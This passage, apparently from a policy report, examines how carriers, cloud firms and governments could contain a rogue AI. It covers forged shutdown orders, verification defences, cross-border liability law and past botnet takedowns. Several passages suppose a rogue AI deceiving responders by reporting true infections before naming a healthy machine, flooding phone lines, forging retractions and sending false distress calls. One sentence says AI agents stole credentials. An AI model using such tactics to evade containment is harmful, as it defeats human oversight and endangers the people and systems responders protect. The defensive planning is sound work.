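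These cases concern disclosing data, and no system went offline. But Kodex's founder, Matt Donahue, said some prospective customers also worried about fake orders to freeze accounts. He said a freeze can build trust because it asks for so little, and the impostor can return later with a bigger request. A rogue AI could build trust in a similar way if it spent a week reporting machines that really were infected before naming a healthy one.

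### Forged orders that took systems offline

Forged disconnection orders have also worked. On 1 October 2025, a domain registrar received a fraudulent legal order and froze the domain name of Kodex, whose service is meant to detect forged orders. Kodex's *Update of Outage On October 1, 2025* (2025) reports that the outage lasted from 8:54 am to 12:47 pm New York time. Kodex's website, portal, connection to customers' software and some email services stopped working, but the attackers did not gain ownership of the domain or access to customer data.

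In 2021 the registrar Tucows handed over several domains, including dark.fail, after receiving a fake court order, according to OnlineDomain's *Peter Sunde explains how a domain name was hijacked from Tucows* (2021). The forger had included a gag order, which is common enough in real investigations and gave Tucows a reason not to ask the domains' owners about the court order, which they could have disputed.

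Both of these forgeries deceived registrars, but in the closest case involving carriers, the attacker didn't have to deceive any carrier's staff. Network operators can publish signed records of which network may announce their addresses, and many carriers automatically reject routes that contradict the records. On 3 January 2024, an attacker logged into the account of Orange España, a large Spanish mobile operator, at the registry RIPE NCC. The password, "ripeadmin", had appeared in a public leak. The attacker published records that assigned Orange's addresses to another network. Because the records had valid signatures, many carriers' systems rejected Orange's real routes, as they were designed to do. APNIC's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* (2024) shows the number of Orange's routes on the internet falling from about 9,200 to 7,400. The worst of the outage lasted from about 14:20 to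 18:00 UTC, and benjojo (2024) writes in *Signed but not secure* that most of the company's nine million or more customers lost access to many websites.

A familiar voice is no longer good evidence that an order is real either. In February 2026, the chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo, asking for urgent help with a foreign transaction. Fraudsters then confirmed the instruction by phone, using an AI clone of a well-known lawyer's voice. The chairman told the finance department to make the transfers, and Fideuram lost €95 million and later recovered about €53 million of it (Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026)).

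Impersonators also target governments. In June 2025 someone used AI to impersonate US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, according to a cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*.

### What each defence stops

| Defence | What it stops | If an attacker controls email | If an attacker controls telephones | If an attacker has the signing keys |
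|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a known number | Fake messages and incoming calls from impostors | Works, if the number did not come from the email | Fails, because the attacker can answer or block the call | Works |
| Contacts registered in advance | Strangers and invented agencies | Fails if the attacker can reset the contact's password by email | Fails if login codes arrive by telephone | Works, unless the keys also open the accounts |
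| Digital signature, which the sender makes with a secret key and anyone can check with a public one | Forged or altered messages | Works | Works | Fails, and automatic systems may obey at once |
| Approval by two people | One person's mistake, or one stolen account | Fails if both approve by email | Fails if both approve by telephone | Fails if the attacker has both people's keys |
| Expiry unless someone confirms | Nothing at first, but it limits how long a false order lasts | Fails if confirmations come by email | Fails if confirmations come by telephone | Fails if a signature alone counts as confirmation |

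Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, recommended that technology companies use callbacks and dedicated police portals, Android Authority reports. A callback works only if the recipient chooses the number. At Fideuram the confirming call came from outside, so the fraudsters controlled both the request and the confirmation. But a callback within the bank would not have helped, because the chairman would have sincerely confirmed the order if the finance department had rung him.

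Registering contacts in advance replaces an unfamiliar email address with an account that has a history. Kodex gives officials a higher rating if they have a long record of valid requests. But hackers have compromised Kodex accounts too, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Target Company That Vets Police Data Requests for Tech Giants*, and a stolen account comes with its owner's good record. Kodex suspended almost 4,000 police users in one year. Personal vouching among network engineers has a similar weakness, because an impostor who takes over a trusted member's account also gains the trust placed in that member.

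Digital signatures are the best defence against large-scale forgery, since a carrier's computer can check one in a fraction of a second. But they prove only that someone used the right key. OpenAI's agents stole stored credentials in July 2026, so the keys for emergency orders would be safer on a separate device that signs only when a person approves than on an ordinary server. Each order also needs a serial number and an end time, or an attacker could resend an old one. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 are a reason not to rely on one signature scheme. Carriers could require two valid signatures based on different kinds of mathematics. If they accepted either one alone, an attacker would only have to break the weaker scheme.

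Requiring two people to approve an order helps if they can judge it separately. A second approver adds little if they sign whatever the director has signed or have seen only the first approver's summary. Ideally, one would have examined the evidence and the other would know which services share the addresses.

Expiry limits the damage from forgeries that get past the other checks. A filter that lapses after an hour unless confirmed would have ended an outage like Kodex's almost three hours sooner. However, a rogue AI could make a genuine filter lapse by blocking the confirmation, for instance by flooding the agency's telephone lines. Carriers could set broad filters, which hurt many innocent users, to expire quickly and let narrow ones run for days.

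### What checking costs

The AI keeps spreading while a carrier checks an order. The table shows how much it spreads in that time, calculated with the same growth formula as the response time budget.

| Time spent checking | Growth if copies double every 2 hours | Every 6 hours | Every 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 19% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 2 hours | 100% | 26% | 3% |
| 24 hours | 4,096-fold | 16-fold | 41% |

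If the number of copies doubles every six hours, a 30-minute callback to verify an order would leave responders with about 6% more copies to find, while waiting a day for a formal request would leave them with 16 times as many.

Whether even a short check is worthwhile depends on what the order would shut down. Let q be the probability that the order is a forgery, H the harm from obeying a forgery, and D the extra harm that the AI does during the check if the order is real. A check that catches every forgery is worthwhile if qH > (1 − q)D, or

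q > D/(H + D).

For an order to block a cloud provider's address range, H might be 20 times D, and a carrier should check the order if the chance of forgery is more than about 5 per cent. For a single home connection, H and D might be equal, and the carrier should block it without checking unless the order is more likely fake than real. Carriers can therefore have different rules for small and large orders. Engineers can also prepare the filter while a colleague calls to verify the order, so that some of the checking adds no delay.

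The 30 minutes may be optimistic, though. The Thai bank's warning in the earlier example changes hands three times, so half-hour callbacks would take 90 minutes in total, during which the number of copies would grow by 19 per cent at the six-hour doubling time. Callbacks also create queues. If 200 carriers ring the agency that issued an order, and ten people there answer calls lasting five minutes each, the last carrier gets its answer after 100 minutes, when the number of copies has grown by 21 per cent. Signatures avoid the queue, so it would make sense to use them for every order and reserve callbacks for the most disruptive.

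Having a single office authenticate emergency orders can make them easier to verify. Under a 2006 American procedure for shutting down mobile networks in a crisis, homeland security officials make the decision and a national coordinating centre authenticates it. Carriers then have only one office to verify, though this also means that an impostor needs to imitate only that office.

### A real sender's mistake

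On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile. There was no missile, but the warning was authentic in that an authorised officer had sent it through the official system. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, a minute-by-minute account.

At 8:05 am, a supervisor started an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message to the officers on duty. The message began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the words "this is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal later reported hearing only "this is not a drill". At 8:07 that officer chose the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt. The other officers who heard the recording knew it was an exercise, but the rules did not require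 anyone to check with them.

By 8:09 the agency's director had told the governor that the alert was false, but the correction did not reach phones and televisions until 8:45, so the agency knew of its mistake for 36 of the 38 minutes. It cancelled the alert at 8:12, which stopped further retransmission but did not recall the messages people had already received. Calls from the public jammed its phone lines. It posted a correction on social media at 8:20, and the governor, who had not known his Twitter password, shared it at 8:24. The agency had not prepared a correction in advance, so staff met to decide what kind of message to send and consulted the federal emergency agency. They reached it on the second attempt, and those on the call agreed within 45 seconds.

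The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it. Hawaii has since prepared a template for corrections and introduced a two-person rule for tests and live alerts, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). The rule would probably have prevented this mistake, since the other officers had understood the recording. A digital signature would not have prevented it, because the officer was authorized to send alerts.

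The head of the FCC's public safety bureau told Congress that the false alarm had also damaged the credibility of later warnings (Fowlkes 2018, in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*). Similarly, if a response team had carriers disconnect the wrong hospital, carriers would probably question its next request more closely.

Retracting a mistaken order to block addresses could take longer than correcting an alert, because every carrier that obeyed would have to remove its own filter. The issuing agency could prepare by writing the retraction in advance and keeping a list of everyone who received the order. It would also have to authenticate the retraction as carefully as the order, since a rogue AI would have reason to forge one to get filters removed.

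## Conflicting laws and liability for carriers and cloud providers

A carrier may have no legal right to act on a request even when it knows the request is genuine. Suppose copies of a rogue AI are attacking hospitals in the United States and Europe from 40 servers in an American cloud company's Singapore region. A logistics firm in Shenzhen rents the servers and does not know about the copies. Some of the traffic crosses a German carrier's network. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, asks the carrier to block the servers' addresses and the cloud company to switch the servers off.

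### The German carrier

CISA's request does not bind the carrier. The BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, can order telecoms companies with more than 100,000 customers to block traffic when there is a specific and serious danger, but it first needs the agreement of Germany's telecoms regulator. CISA would therefore have to convince both agencies before the carrier had to act.

If the carrier wants to help without an order, it needs an exception to the EU's 2015 open internet rules, which generally forbid internet providers to block traffic. ENISA's *Guideline on assessing security measures* (2018) lists three: complying with EU or national law or a court order, protecting the security of networks and users' equipment, and preventing temporary congestion. An American agency's request does not fit the first. The security exception is more promising, and European telecoms regulators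 give the example of blocking an address that is the source of an attack. The exception fits less well if a copy of the AI is computing without attacking anyone, or is attacking only people outside the carrier's network.

A provider may also block traffic "only for as long as necessary". *Safeguarding of open internet access* kept this limit in British law after Britain left the EU. Containment may require a carrier to filter traffic for weeks, and the carrier would have to keep justifying the filter. National regulators decide case by case whether a measure was permissible, so the carrier might learn only afterwards that it had broken the rules. The rules mainly protect end users' internet access, and leave carriers more freedom over traffic they only pass between other networks. The European Commission's *Digital Networks Act* (2026), proposed in January, would amend these rules.

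The Shenzhen firm has no contract with the carrier and would struggle to win damages for servers that were attacking hospitals. The carrier's own customers have a better claim. If the carrier blocks a whole range of addresses, a bakery in Hanover may lose its ordering system. German law caps a telecoms provider's liability to a customer for financial loss at €12,500, but the cap does not apply to intentional harm, and a court might treat the harm from a deliberate filter as intentional. The carrier's lawyers would probably ask for a BSI order, which would satisfy the open internet rules and give the carrier a good defence against its customers' claims.

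### The cloud company in Singapore

The cloud company has also received only a request, but the US government has more power over it. For instance, the government could sanction the Shenzhen firm, which would force the American parent company to stop serving that firm.

Singapore already has a national safe harbour, or legal protection from liability, that might help. Under its Cybersecurity Act, a minister can direct any person or organisation to take measures against a serious and imminent threat, and those who comply in good faith are not liable in civil or criminal law. The threat must be to Singapore, so an attack on hospitals in Ohio might not count unless the minister thought it also endangered Singapore's economy or foreign relations.

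Without a direction from the minister, the company would rely on its contract. Amazon's standard cloud agreement, for example, lets it suspend a customer immediately, on notice, if the customer's use poses a security risk to Amazon's service or to anyone else. Such a clause applies even if the customer is not to blame, as when its servers have been hijacked. The agreement also generally limits damages to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Large customers often negotiate their own terms, though, and a bank may have insisted on more warning.

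The cloud company is in a stronger position than the carrier because it can inspect its own machines before it acts. Its main liability risk comes from outsiders, such as an importer whose containers are stuck in port because the logistics firm's system is down. The importer never agreed to limits on damages like Amazon's, but courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate outsiders for purely financial losses.

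### Laws against obeying foreign orders

Some laws forbid companies from doing what a foreign government wants. The EU's blocking statute of 1996 bars European companies from complying with a list of American laws, mainly sanctions on Cuba and Iran. In November 2018, after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran, the German carrier Telekom Deutschland cancelled the telephone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's Hamburg branch, and the bank sued under the statute. In December 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the ban applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to comply, and that the company may have to prove that it had another reason for cancelling. National courts must also weigh the losses the company would suffer by keeping the customer.

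The statute would not stop a carrier from blocking a rogue AI, because none of the American laws it lists deals with such blocking. But a carrier that cuts off a customer at the US government's request would be wise to record the evidence of an attack at the time, since a court may ask for its reasons three years later.

Chinese law is broader. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations from carrying out other countries' discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens and companies, and those harmed can sue in Chinese courts. The commerce ministry can also prohibit compliance with particular foreign laws. A Chinese company can apply for an exemption, and the ministry normally has to decide within 30 days, or sooner in urgent cases.

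The Shenzhen firm would have little basis for a claim under these laws if the cloud company suspended it under its contract, based on the cloud company's own findings. The firm would have a much stronger claim if American sanctions forced the suspension, and a cloud company with offices in China would have assets at risk there. A binding order may therefore protect the carrier in Germany but expose the cloud company to liability in China.

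### A temporary American shield

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers some protection. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) describes it as a framework for companies to share threat information voluntarily with the government and one another. The cloud company could send the 40 addresses and the AI's file names to its American competitors without being liable for sharing them. But the act's definition of an "entity" excludes foreign governments, so the company would be safer sending the list to the American agency CISA than directly to the BSI.

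The act gives much less help with disconnection. It also authorises monitoring and defensive measures, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* notes, but only on a company's own systems or those of someone who has consented in writing. Measures that substantially harm anyone else's systems do not qualify. The cloud company could argue that switching off a virtual server defends its own hardware, but the act permits defensive measures without extending to them the immunity from lawsuits it gives to monitoring and sharing. A carrier blocking traffic between third parties has a weaker argument. The act would not bind a court in Shenzhen.

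Congress has also let the act lapse twice. It first lapsed from 30 September to 12 November 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). It lapsed again for several days after a renewal ran out on 30 January 2026. The current extension ends on 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026), so on 5 December the act had six days left.

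Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that companies can hardly make long-term plans around a law that keeps expiring.

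### Treaties that move evidence

Governments have been building faster legal channels across borders, but mostly for criminal evidence.

| Channel | What it provides | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance treaties | Evidence, searches and seizures, through each country's authorities | About 10 months on average for requests to the United States, by a 2013 White House review's estimate | Mostly pairs or regional groups of countries |
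| Budapest Convention's 24/7 network | Urgent preservation of data; technical and legal advice | Contacts on duty at all hours, but no fixed deadline for results | About 80 countries, not including China |
| Second Protocol to that convention | Emergency disclosure of stored data; customer details directly from companies | Expedited in emergencies; 30 days for customer details | Opened in May 2022; three years later it still lacked the five ratifications it needed |
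| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Data directly from companies that offer services in the EU, wherever they store it | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | EU countries except Denmark, since 18 August 2026 |
| UN cybercrime convention | Electronic evidence; its own 24/7 network | No general deadline | Opened in October 2025, with China among the signatories; takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification |

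The e-Evidence Regulation is the only one of these laws with a deadline in hours. If the attack put lives in imminent danger, German investigators could require the cloud company to hand over data about the Singapore servers within eight hours. At the six-hour doubling time used earlier, there would be about two and a half times as many copies by then.

The data would help responders identify the customer and perhaps find other copies of the AI, but the investigators could not use the same order to have the servers switched off. They could ask Singapore to seize the servers under a mutual assistance treaty, and Singapore would decide under its own law. If the police ask the company to preserve what is on the servers, the company can still stop the AI after copying the disks. The copied disks may contain the AI, so they have to stay offline.

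All of these are also tools of criminal law. An AI cannot be a defendant, so investigators would presumably have to open a case against its developers or against persons unknown before using these tools.

### When a government acts by itself

If the cloud company refuses to act and Singapore does not compel it, the US government might break into the servers and disable the AI, which could violate Singapore's sovereignty. The US government's best defence might be the plea of necessity, set out in Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann, 2023) explains the conditions. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed or of the international community.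 A state cannot use the plea if it contributed to the situation, or if the obligation in question excludes the plea.

The plea suits a rogue AI in one respect, because a state invoking it doesn't have to show that another state is to blame. Countermeasures, the usual legal response to a hostile operation, can be taken only against a state that has broken international law.

*Plea of necessity*, a page by the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, collects eight governments' views on the plea. Norway thinks that a state may, under certain conditions, disrupt an attack by destroying infrastructure in a third country. The Dutch government could accept the plea if virtually the whole internet became inaccessible, even without physical damage, and Germany would allow it before anyone has established where an operation came from. All eight governments are European except Japan's, so the page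 is no evidence that Singapore or China would agree.

The "only way" condition has defeated most attempts to use the plea. The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that it had to abandon a dam project on the Danube, and tribunals told Argentina that there is always more than one way to handle an economic crisis. Critics object that a complex crisis needs many measures at once, none of which is the only way. Lahmann thinks this problem matters less for cyberattacks, because they usually have a single source. A rogue AI running on thousands of machines would not have a single source, and destroying 40 copies in Singapore might not save any hospitals unless others acted too.

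Lahmann suggests that courts give a state the benefit of the doubt if it had an emergency plan that moved from mild measures to intrusive ones, and followed it. The state should normally notify the other country before acting. A written plan could therefore have legal value as well as save time.

The United States might have more trouble with the rule against contributing to the situation if an American company had built the AI. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law, a state does not lose the plea merely by failing to protect its own networks. Lahmann would deny the plea to a state whose complete neglect of basic security had helped cause the peril. By that reasoning, a government that had ignored clear warnings about a developer might lose it too.

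Lawyers also disagree about whether states should use the plea of necessity in cyberspace at all. Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, knew of no state that had invoked it after a cyber incident, and worried that governments would use it as a pretext to interfere with foreign networks, with incalculable consequences. The closest example to a success that Schaller discusses is Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker aground off Cornwall, in 1967. Britain wanted to burn the leaking oil after other methods had failed, and nobody protested. But everyone could see the tanker, and destroying it did not affect a country's networks. Schaller wants states to agree on procedures before they rely on necessity.

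Some governments may not need the plea to justify a small operation. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a summary of a paper by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, reports that most allies treat sovereignty as a rule that a state can break, while Britain treats it as a guiding principle. Most allies would also not object to operations with negligible effects. The effects of disabling one hijacked server might be negligible, but those of disabling a data centre's network would not.

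A successful plea would not settle who pays, because the articles leave open the question of compensation for material losses. It also would not protect the carrier or the cloud company from claims by their customers.

### A duty to help

In *An e-SOS for Cyberspace*, Duncan Hollis (2011), a law professor at Temple University, proposes a duty to help victims of the most severe cyberattacks. The duty is modeled on the rule that anyone at sea who hears an SOS must give whatever help they reasonably can. Victims could call for help without knowing who was attacking them.

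Hollis would place the duty partly on those with "technical proximity" to the victim. If attack traffic crossed the network of the American carrier Comcast, Comcast would have to help stop it. Russia would have had to block the 2007 attacks on Estonia that crossed its networks, whether or not it was responsible for them. In the Singapore case, the German carrier and the cloud company would both have a duty to act, and Singapore might too.

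In *Eric Jensen responds to Duncan Hollis*, Jensen (2011) doubts that anyone can work out who is close to an attack while it is under way, because victims often don't know what the problem is or where it comes from. The attack on Hugging Face supports this objection, since linking the attacking agents to OpenAI took nine days. Jensen also expects so many calls for help that the National Security Agency could become the first line of defence for much of the world. He expects helpers to worry about revealing their best technology.

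Hollis (2011), in *Duncan B. Hollis Responds to Professors Eric Jensen and Jonathan Zittrain*, replies that distress calls at sea are common too. The US Coast Guard received 31,562 in 2003. States could limit the duty to attacks they consider severe, and could spread the work by having first responders call on others only when needed. Jensen's worry about the number of calls applies less to a rogue AI, which would presumably be much rarer than an ordinary cyberattack. However, an AI could send false distress calls to keep helpers busy.

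Speed is a harder problem. Zittrain (2011), in *Jonathan Zittrain responds to Duncan Hollis*, points out that people have to decide whether to answer each call, which may make the scheme ineffective as attacks become faster and more numerous. Zittrain prefers mutual aid built into software, such as websites that store copies of one another's pages in case one goes down. That would keep pages available during an attack, but it would not stop an AI from spreading. To contain the AI, somebody has to decide what to cut off, unless governments are willing to leave that decision to an automatic rule.

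According to Temple Law School's *Duncan Hollis*, Estonia's foreign minister later urged other governments to adopt an e-SOS system, and a UN expert group included a version of the duty in the norms it recommended in 2015. Those norms are voluntary and address states, so neither company in the Singapore case would have to follow them.

### An international safe harbour

An international safe harbour would protect companies from liability in every participating country when they carried out an emergency order in good faith. The best argument for one is that a company may have to pay for its mistakes but gets little of the benefit when it is right.

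Suppose that cutting off the servers prevents €9 million of damage if the request is justified and causes €1 million of damage if it isn't. Society benefits on average from acting if the request is more than 10 per cent likely to be justified. But if the company would have to pay the whole €1 million and would gain only 1 per cent of the benefit, or €90,000, it should wait until it is about 92 per cent sure the request is justified.

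Complete immunity would create the opposite problem, because the company could then block anyone on the slightest suspicion. It would have little reason to check for forgeries, and a hospital it wrongly disconnected would have nobody to sue. In this example, the company would make the right choice if it paid 1 per cent of the damage from a mistake, or €10,000. Governments could compensate the victims for the rest. No one could calculate such a share precisely in a real emergency, but limited liability plus a public compensation fund looks better than full liability or none.

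It is unclear whether fear of lawsuits causes much delay. Engineers in closed groups have blocked attacks for decades without an international safe harbour, and in the Hugging Face case the companies lost most of their time working out what had happened. Liability probably matters more for cautious companies outside those groups and for security firms that act voluntarily on other people's networks. A few cautious companies could still delay the whole response if enough of the copies were on their servers.

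A government could also abuse the rule by calling an opposition website a rogue AI to get it taken offline, and foreign courts would then have to reject claims from the site's owners. Several NATO members already warn that internet shutdowns may violate human rights, according to ComplexDiscovery. A safe harbour would therefore need a narrow definition of an emergency, short time limits and a court that could review the evidence afterwards. Countries that disagree about censorship would find it hard to negotiate these terms. The UN adopted its cybercrime convention five years after deciding to draft it, and the convention still had to be ratified.

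A few governments could start sooner by passing matching laws and recognising one another's emergency orders. If the United States, Germany and Singapore did so, both companies would be protected in the three countries whose courts they probably fear most. The Shenzhen firm could still sue them in China.

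## Cloud and security firms as cross-border responders

A government that wants a server abroad switched off has to ask someone in that country, but the company that runs the server may be able to switch it off from its headquarters within minutes. Customers agree to this when they sign up. Amazon's standard contract, for example, allows immediate suspension. Large software companies can do more. Microsoft receives signs of attack from Windows computers in nearly every country, so it may notice a pattern that each national response team sees only part of. It can also send those computers an update that removes a malicious program.

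An update only helps owners who install it. Microsoft published a patch against the Conficker worm four weeks before it began spreading among Windows computers on 21 November 2008. In January 2009 about 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch, according to one estimate in The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security. Microsoft and its allies needed another way to contain the worm, and eventually asked more than 100 domain registries for help.

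### Blocking Conficker's domain names

Conficker's author wanted to send instructions to millions of machines without relying on a fixed address that defenders could block. Each infected computer therefore used the date to calculate 250 new domain names every day, and tried to contact them every few hours. The author could calculate the same names, register one and put new code there. The machines accepted only code with the author's digital signature, so nobody else could take them over by registering a name first.

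Researchers soon worked out the calculation and could list the names in advance. If they registered every name before the author did, the infected machines would contact the researchers' servers, known as sinkholes, which recorded the connections and sent no instructions. The security firm FireEye had just tried this against Srizbi, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller). It held Srizbi for about two weeks until the cost became too high, and the criminals then regained control.

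Money was a problem with Conficker too. The security firm Support Intelligence was registering 500 domain names a day at its own expense, and on 28 January 2009 it asked ICANN for help with the fees, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010). On 3 February, ICANN's managers, Microsoft, the FBI and the three companies that ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz happened to be at the same conference in Atlanta. ICANN waived its fees, which nobody had asked it to do before. By the time the Conficker Working Group announced itself on 12 February, it had registered every domain name Conficker could use for the next ten days.

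By then the worm had been spreading for 12 weeks. Even the 15 days since the appeal to ICANN would be a long time in an AI emergency.

A second version of the worm also used China's domain ending, .cn. The group had worried about this, but the Chinese registry agreed to help soon after a public holiday ended. Some analysts cited by The Rendon Group say the registry also took over names that other people already owned, without checking them first. China kept the data from its own sinkhole, and sharing data with the Americans caused conflict.

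### From eight domain endings to 110

Conficker's author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day across 110 top-level domains, most of them assigned to countries. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) dates this version's discovery to 4 March. The worm was due to start using the new names on 1 April.

Each machine would try only 500 of the 50,000 names, or 1 per cent. If the group failed to block m of them and the author used them all, the chance that a given machine would find one that day was about

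1 − 0.99^m.

One missed name would have given the author about 1 per cent of the machines. If one of the 110 registries had refused to help, and the names were spread evenly, about 455 names a day would have stayed open to registration, enough to reach 99 per cent of the machines. Registering them all would have been expensive, but registering one a day would have reached half the machines in about ten weeks.

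ICANN had never tried to contact all these registries in an emergency. Some of its contact details were wrong or led to people with no authority to act. Some registries wanted a court order, and Piscitello points out that because the list changed daily, waiting even one day for a court could hamper the response. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Still, the vast majority cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked all the names.

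A week later the author evaded the blocks. The new version could pass code directly between infected machines, without domain names. The author used this to install a spam program and fake antivirus software. Piscitello concludes that blocking domain names does not scale.

### What the group counted as success and failure

Nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed thought the responders had kept the author from controlling the botnet. The responders did miss two or three domain names in March, which helped the author move nearly a million machines to the new version. But most of the infected machines stayed on the older versions, and the author never used them for a major attack. It is hard to say how much credit the responders deserve, because nobody identified the author or found out what the botnet was for. Some researchers thought the publicity had scared the author off.

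Members called the effort to clean infected machines an "absolute failure". A year after the worm appeared, its older versions were still on 5 to 13 million computers. After seven years, more than 600,000 internet addresses still showed infections, according to Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating*.

Blocking the names took the cooperation of about 110 registries. To clean the machines, the group would have had to reach their owners through thousands of network operators. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's material, records more than 12,000 autonomous systems with infected addresses on a single day. The group's members were volunteers, many with full-time jobs elsewhere, and several burned out. Some country registries later stopped blocking names, partly because of the cost.

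### Takedowns, a lucky discovery and wartime aid

Private firms and researchers have also acted across borders with court orders, at a government's invitation and with no authorisation at all.

| Action | Who authorised it | Time to prepare | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking Conficker's names, 2009 | Registries, with fee waivers from ICANN | 15 days from the appeal to ICANN | Millions of infected machines and a channel that needed no names |
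| Deleting PlugX, 2024–2025 | Each participating government; in the United States, a court | About ten months from the capture of the control server | Infections in countries that did not take part |
| Seizing Lumma's domains, May 2025 | A US court, with police action in other countries | Eight days from Microsoft's lawsuit to the announcement, after a longer investigation | The operators, who rebuilt within weeks |
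| Registering WannaCry's domain, May 2017 | Nobody | About seven hours after the worm began to spread | Files already encrypted, and later versions without the flaw |
| Helping Ukraine, 2022 | Ukraine's government and parliament | Three hours for the first new malware; about ten weeks to move much of the government's data | Russia's ability to keep attacking |

PlugX is a spying program, one version of which spread on USB sticks. In September 2023 the French security firm Sekoia paid $7 for the internet address of an abandoned control server, and infected machines in more than 170 countries began contacting it. Sekoia could have told the program to delete itself, but that would have meant changing strangers' computers without permission, so Sekoia offered to let each government decide for its own territory. France began deleting the program in July 2024. The FBI removed it from about 4,258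 computers under US court warrants between August 2024 and January 2025. Sekoia had the means to delete the program from the start, so most of the delay came from getting permission.

Lumma was a program that criminals rented to steal passwords. Microsoft counted 394,000 infected Windows computers in two months, and a federal court in Georgia let it seize or block about 2,300 domains. Europol and a Japanese partner helped with servers in their regions. The US Justice Department seized two more domains on 19 May 2025. Lumma's operators announced three replacements the next day, and the department seized those a day later. By July, Lumma's activity was close to its old level, according to the security firm Trend Micro.

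Police often prepare for longer than this. Investigators in several countries worked for nearly two years before they took down the Emotet botnet in January 2021, and the botnet was back by November. Police need time to gather evidence for arrests and to find all the control servers, because the criminals can rebuild from any that are left. Responders to a rogue AI could skip gathering evidence for arrests, but they would still have to find the AI's copies.

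Botnets remain common despite takedowns. Spamhaus, which tracks malicious servers, found 17,258 botnet control servers in the first half of 2025, 26 per cent more than in the previous six months. In December 2024, Germany seized the control servers of BADBOX, a botnet of cheap household devices. Ireland's NCSC reports that the nonprofit Shadowserver has since redirected traffic from nearly 3 million infected devices. This keeps the devices from reaching the criminals' servers, but it would not stop an AI already running on the devices.

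The WannaCry worm, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom, was stopped much faster because of a flaw. Before doing any damage, it tried to connect to a particular domain name, and it shut itself down if the connection succeeded. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that nobody owned the name and registered it for about $11 on 12 May 2017, without knowing that this would stop the worm. Attackers then tried to knock the domain offline, which could have restarted the spread. Responders would be right to look for a similar switch in a rogue AI's code at once, but they can't plan on finding one.

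Microsoft detected a new destructive program in Ukraine hours before the Russian invasion on 24 February 2022. It told the Ukrainian government and updated its antivirus software within three hours. Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices so that ministries could copy their records and move them to data centres abroad. A week before the invasion, Ukraine's parliament had changed a law that kept government data out of public clouds, and without that change the move would probably have taken longer. Ukraine wanted the help and could say which systems mattered most. In an AI emergency, companies might have to act on computers whose owners had not asked for help and did not know their machines were infected.

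### Who gave them the right

The Conficker group disabled domain names without oversight from a regulator. It wrongly took down a few legitimate sites, but restored them quickly when the owners complained. One member described the US government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although the government funded some of the research the group relied on. Piscitello quotes a security expert who warned that people forgive broken rules more easily the first time.

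A court order is not always enough of a safeguard. In June 2014 a federal court in Nevada, having heard only Microsoft's side, gave Microsoft control of more than 20 domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service criminals were using to direct malware. Microsoft was supposed to let legitimate traffic through, but it made a technical mistake, and No-IP said about 1.8 million of its customers lost service. The companies settled within two weeks. In an emergency there may be no time to hear both sides beforehand, so the owner of a disconnected system would need a quick way to object afterwards.

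Companies can also choose whom to help. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Crimea. The following year the Pentagon signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. A contract makes help more dependable, but mainly for customers who can pay, and a hospital in a poor country may have no contract with any firm that could protect it.

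Home governments can overrule a company's choice, as the United States did when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026. Foreign governments can influence it too. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it that India had not joined. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara sued in Delhi. The episode might make Indian officials wary of trusting an American cloud company with emergency powers over Indian customers.

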